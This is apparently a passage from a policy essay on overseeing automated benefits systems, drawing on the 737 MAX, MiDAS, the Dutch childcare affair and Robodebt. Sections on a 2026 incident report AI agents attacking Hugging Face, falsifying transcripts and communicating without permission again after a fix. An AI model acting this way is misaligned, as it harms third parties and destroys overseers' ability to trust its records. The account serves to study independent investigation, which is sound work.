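The threshold doesn't require a review body to stop a benefits system over one wrong decision, which would be absurd. The 10% figure was based on a system going six months without another review, but here the reviewers can check another file in 20 minutes. A body that receives only 20 files a month could take four or five months to finish the test, so it should act on a lower score.

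### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

The FAA once had to decide whether to suspend a failing system with far less data and far more at stake. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic flight-control system called MCAS pushed it down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. MCAS was conventional software, so the case is mainly evidence about how a regulator decides under pressure.

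According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive on 7 November, a binding order that told pilots how to respond, and then completed a risk analysis. The analysis, dated 3 December, projected that without a software fix there could be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, even with the directive in force. These figures appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

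The fifteen crashes were projected over 30 years, while the FAA was deciding whether to keep the fleet flying for another seven or eight months. If the risk were the same for every aircraft in every year, the chance of another fatal crash among about 350 aircraft flying until July would have been a little over 2%. This is a rough calculation, and 2% is a lot when a crash kills everyone on board, but it suggests how competent officials could have talked themselves into waiting.

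The bigger problem was the projection's assumption about how pilots would respond. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to respond properly within ten seconds, amid what Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, called a "cacophony" of alarms. If one in ten had failed to do so, the chance of a crash by July would have been about 20%. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

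Estimates like this can be little more than guesses. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, once needed the same kind of figure for a different fault, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The pilots he consulted gave very different answers, so he chose an average, which was also one in 100.

The FAA did have a trigger, which requires it to issue at least an airworthiness directive when the projected risk to a fleet is above 0.02. The figure for the MAX was 15.4, or 770 times that limit. But the FAA had already issued its directive in November, so the trigger didn't oblige it to do anything more. The agency told Roll Call that it had used the analysis to validate the directive (*FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019).

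Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which increased the harm that a wrong decision could do. An authority also increases the potential harm if it moves new types of claim onto a system already under suspicion. The committee never learned which senior FAA officials knew about the analysis. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019, he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

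On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. By 12 March China, Britain, France and other countries had grounded the aircraft, but the FAA announced that evening that it had no basis to do so. The same day an FAA engineer drafted an estimate that put the risk at more than 13 times the guideline. An official said this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. Engineers in the Seattle office had also recommended grounding the aircraft because the crashes looked similar, The Independent reports. Nobody completed the draft estimate or put it through management review, because the engineers lacked detailed flight data.

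On 13 March, Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS can activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. If the draft estimate was right, there had been about a 1.4% chance of another crash in the three days since the last one. A short wait for decisive evidence can be reasonable, but the FAA could not have known that the evidence would arrive within three days.

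The fix was not ready in July 2019 either. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reports that the grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than 20 billion dollars. The decision to keep flying had relied on a repair date that proved more than a year too early. Review bodies should treat a designer's promised repair date with caution, since *C* grows with every month of delay.

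Later reviews faulted the method more than the people who followed it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's response followed its risk assessment process, HSToday reports. But the agency lacked measurements of how pilots react in abnormal situations, according to AVweb. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found no guidance on handling uncertainty and only one recognised expert in the method at the FAA. It recommended that the agency study independent peer review and called it critical that the administrator and senior staff understand the results. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel.

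Some of these weaknesses seem to persist. In 2023 an engine safety device let smoke into two 737 MAX aircraft after bird strikes. One FAA team wanted interim changes to take-off procedures, but the board with the final say refused. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the inspector general reported in 2026 that the FAA had followed its policy but the board had not addressed all the concerns of the agency's investigators. The investigators thought the risk process "relied too heavily on human judgement".

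A benefits system is easier to test than an aircraft because reviewers can examine hundreds of its decisions without waiting for another failure. But its failures are harder for outsiders to notice. Foreign regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX because its crashes were public, whereas nobody outside the authority may hear about 40 wrong refusals a day.

### Triggers and judgement on the day

The FAA's trigger was strict about the number but weak about the response. A useful trigger has to say what the review body must do, and by when. For a benefits system, parliament or the review body might set these before launch:

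| Trigger | What the review body must do |
|---|---|
| Ten overturned refusals of one kind in a month | Start a sequential test of that kind of case within two working days |
| The test score reaches 2.89 | Suspend that kind of decision the same day |
| A suspected common error leads to an eviction | Send all similar cases to officers the same day |
| The authority withholds logs for three days | Suspend all adverse decisions until it supplies them |

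The main argument for setting suspension triggers in advance is that people choose them before they know whom the result will embarrass. Without a trigger, members who want to stop a system have to justify themselves, and they may have to do it just as a minister is about to announce the system's success. A trigger shifts that burden to those who want to continue. For example, a rule could ground an aircraft type after two similar crashes within six months, until the regulator can rule out a common cause. That rule would have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, the day of its second crash, though it is easy to write such a rule in hindsight.

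There are good reasons not to let a trigger stop the system automatically. Whoever controls the measurement can influence the result, for example by making it harder to appeal. Outsiders can exploit the trigger too, and a firm that expects to lose a tender could submit many complaints to halt the award. The trigger may also fire on the last day of the month, when a million payments are due, more than the officers can handle. It may also miss the most serious fault because nobody thought to measure it.

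Numbers can also be falsely reassuring. An authority with a score of 2.8 may announce that it is below the limit, even though one more error would put it above. The figure of 15.4 crashes looked precise but depended on a guess about pilots.

Members who decide on the day can take account of all this, but that is also when they are most vulnerable to pressure. A sensible compromise is to make suspension the default once a trigger fires. It then takes effect within 24 hours unless two thirds of the members vote against it and publish their reasons under their own names. The members should also be free to suspend the system before any trigger fires, because the list of triggers will never be complete.

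Parliament should expect many of these suspensions to be unnecessary. If the threshold is 10% and the reviewers' estimates are accurate, about nine in ten systems suspended just above the threshold will turn out to be sound. The review body should publish that expectation before the launch. Otherwise the minister can present the first few false alarms as proof that the reviewers are too nervous, and the reviewers may wait for certainty next time.

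## What to do once the system is suspended

Suspending the benefits system stops it from wrongly refusing more claims, but the cleaner still has no housing benefit and no explanation. Officers have to take over the system's work while they find out how it handled everyone else's claims. Some tasks can't wait, because a landlord may evict a family next week and an engineer may overwrite the faulty version tonight.

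| Task | Deploying authority | Review body | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep urgent services running | Pays people who could lose a home or go without food | Checks how long payments take | Same day |
| Preserve evidence | Copies the logs and the exact system version | Keeps a second copy | Same day, before any repair |
| Freeze adverse decisions | Stops collecting debts and penalties | Decides which decisions the freeze covers | Within two days |
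| Tell those affected | Writes, phones and visits | Checks that the message is accurate | Within two weeks |
| Find and re-decide wrong cases | Decides each case from the original file | Approves the search and samples the results | Within a month |
| Compensate | Pays | Publishes how many people are waiting | As officers decide each case |
| Investigate | Hands over records and releases staff for interviews | Investigates, or appoints someone who will | Same week |
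| Restart | Applies, with evidence | Decides whether the system meets the conditions | When the evidence is ready |

The authority carries out most of the work after a suspension because it has the staff, the money and the legal duty. If the review body decided the claims again itself, it would later have to review its own decisions.

### The first two days

The authority should sort waiting claims by what will happen if nobody pays, rather than by the date they arrived. A tenant with an eviction notice comes before someone who is owed another ten euros for last month. If an officer can't decide an urgent claim in time, the authority can make a provisional payment. Suppose it pays 400 euros a month to each of 800 people with back-pay claims, and a quarter of them turn out not to qualify. The overpayments come to 80,000 euros a month. The authority should write them off unless the claimant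 lied, because otherwise the emergency payments will leave people with new debts.

Tenders can usually wait longer than benefits. But a hospital whose supply contract expires on Friday needs a short extension of the old one.

The authority has to copy the system before anyone repairs it. The copy should include the model, its instructions, the tools available to it and the contents of the databases it used. Without those contents, the same software can give a different answer in May because an income limit changed in April. A company that hosts the model may also retire it, so the contract should require the company to keep the version used for the decisions.

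A quick repair can destroy evidence, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI began a security investigation because its agents had overloaded an internal service. It replaced the service the next day, which may have been sensible containment but erased the messages the agents had left there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on the attack, says the outside investigators saw only one agent transcript from before the replacement. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The authority should therefore store its copies of a suspended system's records where neither the agents nor the designer can change them.

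A freeze on adverse decisions means that the authority stops acting on them while officers check whether they were right. It has to tell its debt collectors, and any employer deducting money from someone's wages, about the freeze. It should also suspend appeal deadlines.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows what can happen without a prompt freeze on collection. In 2017 the state began deducting money from the wages of a mother it had wrongly pursued, leaving her 1,359 euros of about 3,718 gross each month. The deductions continued until 2022, the year after the government resigned over the affair, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*.

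### Why the fallback decays

All of this assumes somebody can still decide claims by hand. If only the refusals go back to people, about 19 officers can handle them. If the whole system stops, deciding two million claims a year at 20 minutes each takes about 380 officers. An authority that has kept only 19 will add about 7,600 claims to its backlog every working day.

The officers it has kept will also become less useful. Suppose it starts with 100 experienced caseworkers, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and it replaces none. After three years it has 51. If lack of practice has slowed them from three claims an hour each to two, the team's capacity has fallen from 300 claims an hour to 102.

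The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people skilled, but they are still expected to take over when something unusual happens. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next without the automation. If benefits officers are similar, they will remember how to enter a claim but may no longer notice that an income figure looks odd.

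An authority can slow the decline by having people practise regularly on real files. Suppose 38 employees who have other jobs each spend one day a fortnight deciding claims without seeing the system's answer. That is twice the number needed for refusals. At 60,000 euros for a full-time post of 220 days, their time would cost about 270,000 euros a year. The review body could also use their roughly 20,000 decisions a year in its audits.

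Two full-day drills a year would add about 20,000 euros in salaries. In a drill, the authority moves some live claims from the system to the reserve staff without warning and times how long they take to make the first correct payment. It may find that half the staff's passwords have expired, or that nobody remembers how to send a letter without the system.

A reserve also makes a suspension easier to justify. In the earlier example, suspending a sound system for six months cost 2 million euros, half of it to bring officers back. If the reserve saves that half, the review body should suspend the system when the probability of a fault exceeds 5%, instead of 10%. But a reserve of 38 people can't do the work of 380, so for a complete shutdown the authority would also need an agreement to borrow staff from other offices and a rule that continues existing payments at their last approved amount.

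### Michigan's false fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, searched unemployment claims for signs of fraud. For almost two years it also issued findings of fraud without an official's approval. Although it was conventional software, it had the kind of power an AI administrator would have.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93%. By May 2017 the state had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year from a later group of about 28,000, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

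In 2018, IEEE Spectrum reported that the agency's completed review had overturned 85% of about 40,000 findings the system made alone, and 44% of about 22,600 in which staff played some part. The often-quoted 93% therefore describes only the first cases reviewed. Even 44% is a terrible record, but staff involvement seems to have helped, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

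Claimants and their lawyers gave the first warnings, and some sued in 2015. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the finding of fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) calls this a 92% error rate. Appeals are a poor measure of error, but here the first review of the files found almost the same rate.

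The auditor also found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. MiDAS had sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. An authority shouldn't rely on the same accounts to tell people it is correcting such a mistake. It should write to them, phone them and, if necessary, visit them. The cleaner's letter should say that the refusal may be wrong, that officers are checking it, and that she doesn't have to apply again.

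Even a good letter won't reach people who gave up before the system made a decision, so the authority has to look for them in the records of abandoned claims.

By August 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million it should not have taken, but the refunds did not compensate people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime. They sued for damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and the state argued, among other things, that they had sued too late. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed their claim. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, seven to nine years after the findings.

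### What caused the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Many accounts of the Dutch affair blame an algorithm. In April 2026 Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, wrote that "a self-learning system" had wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud in 2021. The families and the harm were real, but the accusations went back many years, and 2021 was when the government resigned. The number has also grown, with 43,753 victims recognised by the state by the end of 2025, according to the government's March 2026 answers to the Tweede Kamer.

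From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

But the score only selected people for a check. Officials decided what happened next, and they applied the law very harshly. If a parent received 10,000 euros for childcare and could not prove that she had paid 200 euros of her own share, officials could demand all 10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. If officials also attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence, the parent could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

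Officials also identified families without using the model. In 2014 they stopped benefits for more than 200 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used.

The compensation scheme's rules support this account. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), assessors look for five signs that officials were biased against a parent:

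- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too many documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing but didn't ask for it.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five concern what officials did. But the state wrote them to decide who should receive money, not to explain the whole affair, and they don't show how officials chose which families to investigate. The model may have sent many parents into these investigations, especially those without Dutch nationality.

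So the self-learning algorithm was not the only cause of the affair. Even with a fair model, officials would probably still have ruined families whom they suspected for other reasons. A discriminatory model would still have led to unfair checks under a milder law, but parents would have faced much smaller bills. An investigator who examined only the software would have missed the severity of the law, which was the main reason the debts were so large.

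### Compensation in the Netherlands in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for help, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Recognised victims get back the money the state wrongly collected and receive at least 30,000 euros in total, along with debt relief and free legal aid. The average after the full assessment is about 40,400 euros, and around 60% of victims received exactly the minimum. The government told the Tweede Kamer in December 2025 that families that had used every scheme except the one for additional damage had received an average of about 117,500 euros in money and support.

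The whole operation had cost 6.9 billion euros by the end of 2025, or about 158,000 for each recognised victim. The government expects to need up to 11.6 billion.

A quick first check meant to identify victims early missed 14,805 people whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of the total. An authority can use a quick check to decide whom to pay first, but shouldn't use it to turn anyone away. Searches of computer records can miss cases too. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins by its own models, it first found three and later a fourth, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

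The courts could not make the Dutch operation meet its deadlines. By the end of 2025 they had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that the penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, accepted that the system could not handle the number of victims and had therefore not complied with the law.

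The longest delays are in claims for additional damage, such as a lost job, home or business. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had filed such claims, and the government expected about 26,000 in total. Palmen estimated that the commission that originally handled them would have needed another ten to twenty years. She has been moving parents to two faster routes, a foundation called SGH, where parents tell their story, and an online service called MijnHerstel. Both mainly use standard amounts for each kind of loss.

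The faster routes are also behind. By July about 2,300 parents had registered with MijnHerstel, but only about 75 had signed a settlement. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a progress report from September, describes that route as speeding up. SGH closes about 300 cases a month and needs to close at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. At 300 a month, SGH would need two years to close the 7,250 requests it had in July, even if no more arrived.

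Paying everyone a standard sum is faster but less accurate. The newspaper NRC reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen disputes this. She says the tax authority's mailing records show that it sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied, so nobody can tell from those records alone who was a victim. She refuses to reopen the assessments because that would delay other claims and frighten people whom the state had promised certainty. Some overpayment is probably acceptable for the sake of speed, but complete records would have reduced the dispute over who was a victim.

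Children may have claims of their own. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children of the mother who had lost part of her wages. She had received 197,092 euros, while the children had received between 6,000 and 8,000 each under a separate scheme. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard, the court considered the family exceptional, so other children won't automatically win. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag en de uitspraak van de*, members of parliament including van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have since questioned the government about the ruling.

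For the cleaner, a workable scheme would pay the missing benefit with interest as soon as an officer confirms the error. It would add a fixed sum for common consequences, such as a late-rent charge, without requiring receipts. Only people with larger losses would need an individual assessment. The authority would have to hire assessors at the start, while it still expected few such cases.

### Investigation without blame

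While officers correct the cases, somebody has to find out why the system failed. *Independent Oversight*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, assigns the analysis of failures and near misses to an independent board. The review body can do this analysis itself, but if it approved the feature that failed, it should appoint someone else.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is the best-known model. It investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport, but doesn't run airlines, certify aircraft or fine anyone. Its investigators determine the probable cause and recommend changes, and the transport department has to respond. Manufacturers and airlines can take part because they know the equipment, but they can't send their lawyers or insurers. Federal law also bars the use of the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for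 damages.

This separation makes witnesses less guarded. In the cleaner's case, the engineer who wrote the income calculation may know that a manager cancelled a test involving back pay to meet a deadline. If she keeps quiet, the investigators may blame a line of code and miss the cancelled test, and a manager could cancel a similar test on the next project.

The people harmed can reasonably object that they are owed more than a list of causes. A cleaner who reads that "communication between teams was inadequate" does not learn who knew of the error and left it in place. If nobody is named and held to account, the next official may take the same risk. The Dutch cabinet resigned together in January 2021, but its prime minister led the next government. Prosecutors also decided that January not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

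Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every important decision, but judged by the decision rather than the outcome. Reviewers would check whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warnings in writing. An official who accepted the income rule after lawyers had approved it might have a good defence, but one who ignored six appeals officers would not. The public would learn who made the decision, but only the supervisor would know who had challenged it.

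An authority can meet much of both demands by running two separate inquiries, each with access to the original logs, emails and contracts. Safety investigators would publish the causes without recommending punishment, and would not share staff's statements to them with the other inquiry. A court or disciplinary body would decide who was responsible, using the documents and its own interviews. People who destroyed evidence or lied to the safety investigators would lose their protection.

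Sometimes the only proof of misconduct will be a statement that the disciplinary body can't use. The cleaner may then learn why the system failed but never see anyone punished. That is a loss, but it is easier to defend if she already has her money and a named official has explained the decision to her.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a recent test of how much outsiders can learn about a complex AI failure. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

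The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports what METR says a thorough investigation would need. Wijk and colleagues describe the access they had.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two known models, but not the one behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
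| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This preserved the evidence but left the investigators unable to run experiments on the model.

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Because their draft pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. A single short visit would have given them a narrower picture.

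The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They relied on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The assistants made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The investigators found no sign that the assistants had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A public investigator should at least repeat the main searches with an unrelated model and read a random sample of the transcripts by hand.

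Wijk and colleagues established in detail what the agents did and how they reasoned. They could not rule out that agents had altered some records without leaving a trace. They did not establish why training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also kept them from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

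OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, apart from a description of the terms. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. But they admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected judgement calls during editing. They stand by their findings. OpenAI published its own report the same day, which the investigators had not seen beforehand. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered what the company had still not disclosed.

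A LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies refuse. That seems the right standard for investigating an AI administrator. OpenAI, the company under investigation, was fairly generous, but it still set the dates and decided which data to supply, and the questions needed its agreement. A benefits authority that had wrongly refused thousands of people should not have that much say over its own investigation.

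### Conditions for restart

Restarting the system as soon as the designer reports a repair is risky, though the authority will want to do it. OpenAI approved new tests on 7 July, the day after it replaced the affected service. By the evening of 8 July, agents were communicating without permission again. OpenAI had removed one way to misbehave, but the agents still tended to look for others.

The review body could require the following before it lets the benefits system decide back-pay claims again:

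- The investigators can reproduce the fault in the preserved version, and the repaired version decides the same files correctly.
- The repaired version passes new secret tests, including cases that have nothing to do with back pay, since a repair can break something else.
- It processes 300 live back-pay cases in parallel with officers, without sending any letters, and makes no errors. If 40 such cases arrive each day, this takes eight working days and puts the likely error rate below about 1%.
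- The authority has paid the urgent cases and has the staff and money to finish the rest by a published date.
- A new trigger covers the fault, and the reserve officers stay in place.

Under the fourth condition, the authority must have a credible plan to compensate the people it wronged, but it can restart the system before everyone has been compensated. Otherwise, a slow redress scheme could keep a reliable system switched off for years while other claimants waited for officers to handle their cases. The plan is required because the authority might otherwise move those officers to other work after the restart and forget the people it had wronged.

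Sometimes nobody will find the cause. A language model may misread back pay for reasons its designer can't trace, leaving no line of code to correct. The review body can still allow a restart if a conventional program calculates the income and the model only collects the documents. It should call this a workaround, so that nobody later removes the program thinking the model has been repaired.

The system can also return in stages. It might grant claims in the first month, propose refusals for officers to decide in the second, and regain the power to refuse in the third if the audits stay clean. Some powers need not return. Michigan stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings alone in 2015 but kept using software from the same period. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) called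 that software "antiquated", and the agency had still not replaced it.

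## Who checks the review body

A review body can fail too, and its failure may be harder to notice than the system's. If the body wrongly clears the benefits system, the authority can tell the cleaner, her lawyer and any journalist who asks that independent experts have already looked into it. In Australia, the government used an ombudsman's report in this way to defend an unlawful debt scheme for more than two years.

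### Four kinds of failure

A review body is captured when it has come to see the system the way the authority that runs the system does. This can happen without bribery, because members may depend on the authority for every fact, work in its building and want to seem reasonable to people they meet each week. The best way to detect capture is to compare drafts of the body's reports with the final versions. If findings disappear and no new evidence explains why, the reviewers are probably giving in to the authority. A report that softens a little isn't suspicious, since an authority naturally asks only for changes that help it.

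Other bodies approve by habit. The members still open the files, but after 200 sound proposals they no longer expect to find a problem in the next one. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a body has this habit, because the authority may submit only good proposals. A better sign is that the members spend the same 20 minutes on a new language model as on a reworded letter.

A body may also intervene too much, because newspapers and ministers punish it only for the faults it misses. In the earlier example, the body should suspend the benefits system if the probability of a fault exceeds 10%. A member who would lose her reputation over a missed fault, but nothing over a needless suspension, has a personal threshold close to zero. This will eventually be detectable from her record. If every system the body suspended had at least a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that 30 suspended systems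 in a row all proved sound would be at most about 4%.

Finally, a review body may serve mainly to absorb blame. The authority consults it late, on decisions the body can't change, and mentions it whenever someone complains. This shows when the authority cites the review in press releases about questions the reviewers never examined.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services launched in 2015 to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. It used simple automation with no machine learning, so it offers little evidence about how an AI system goes wrong, but a good deal about how a reviewer copes with an automated programme that a government wants to keep.

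*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes how the scheme took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they couldn't. Some demands concerned wages from as far back as 2010.

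For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The scheme averages her annual pay of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each fortnight she claimed. She gets a demand for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

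The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. (The system in the cleaner's case makes the opposite mistake by failing to spread her income.) Before automation, officials had sometimes used averages as a last resort. Automation let the department plan 866,857 checks and expect savings of about A$1 billion.

The Federal Court put the unlawful Robodebt debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government collected more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a broader government count of more than 500,000 victims.

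Some officials had known of the legal problem from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law did not support calculating entitlements this way. A brief to the minister in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would have to change. The proposal a cabinet committee approved the next month mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

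### What the Ombudsman asked for and what he received

In January 2017, after weeks of bad press, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on his own initiative. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and can recommend changes but not order them. According to one official's account of the first meeting, the Ombudsman's staff planned to focus on how the department ran the scheme and were "comfortable with the policy position". The scope therefore nearly excluded the legality of averaging before the investigation began.

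That same day, a policy official at Social Services telephoned one of the department's lawyers. The lawyer later recalled hearing that the department needed a legal basis for using averages as a last resort. Eight days later she advised "on a general basis" that using them this way was lawful, without knowing what data the department would use. The Royal Commission that examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023 found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

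On 30 January the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report for comment. One official saw "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", because the office was short of time and might copy and paste whatever the department supplied. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", especially the sections on accuracy and fairness. Review bodies normally let agencies correct factual errors, and these officials thought the outline repeated mistakes from the press. Their emails don't show how many of their sentences the Ombudsman used.

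In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. The lawyer found the 2014 advice and told her colleagues that the request covered it. Her manager agreed, but the department sent only the new, favourable advice.

The Ombudsman's staff noticed that something was missing because Human Services had given them the 2015 ministerial brief, which included a remark about legislation. They asked Social Services again, and on 1 March it sent both pieces of advice and said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. The Royal Commission found that Human Services had made no such adjustment.

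The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary who approved this reply, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared Catherine Halbert, the official who sent the reply to be passed on. She had taken over the subject only weeks before the investigation began, and had told a colleague that the explanation was true. A false account can reach a reviewer through people who believe it, so the sender's honesty is a poor test of whether the account is true. The Royal Commission thought the falsehood was plain from the instructions the lawyers received in 2014. A reviewer who asks for legal advice should always ask to see the question the lawyers were answering too.

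### A report that became a shield

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 recommended clearer letters and more help for people who had to use the online system. It also said that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". They were accurate in the sense that the computer did the arithmetic correctly, but the Ombudsman had compared the scheme with its own business rules rather than with the law.

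Careful readers disagree about what the report found. The National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises it as finding that the scheme complied with legislation. The Royal Commission criticised its "abstention from comment and a lack of clarity", which had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission found the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's supporters a defence against critics.

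The departments' deception explains only part of this. By 1 March the Ombudsman's office had the unfavourable advice and the ministerial brief. It had also drafted a passage on whether the scheme was legal, but the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, left it out. The Royal Commission thought he should have tried to get the legal question resolved, and could have published the passage even without an answer. These findings do not suggest that he acted dishonestly. He could have said in one sentence that the department's lawyers had given conflicting advice and that his report did not settle the question.

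On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The department accepted the ruling in that one case and did not appeal, so no court had to decide the point for everyone. One appeals official had worried that leaving such a ruling uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". By mid-April the tribunal had overturned ten debts from the automated scheme.

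That July the barrister Peter Hanks argued in a public lecture at a conference that the scheme appeared to be unlawful, and he criticised the Ombudsman for not asking whether it was. Nine people from Human Services had registered for the conference, and one of the department's senior lawyers emailed a running commentary to his superiors. Before the conference, an executive had suggested calling the Ombudsman's office, which was also due to speak, to say that "further negativity" would help nobody.

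The Royal Commission found that the problem would probably have come to light if Christian Porter, the social services minister, had promptly requested advice on the scheme's legal basis in early 2017 (The New Daily (2023)). The scheme continued until September 2019, 29 months after the Ombudsman's report, when the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking lawyer, advised that the averaging did not comply with the law.

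### Reforms and settlements

Five of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern the Ombudsman:

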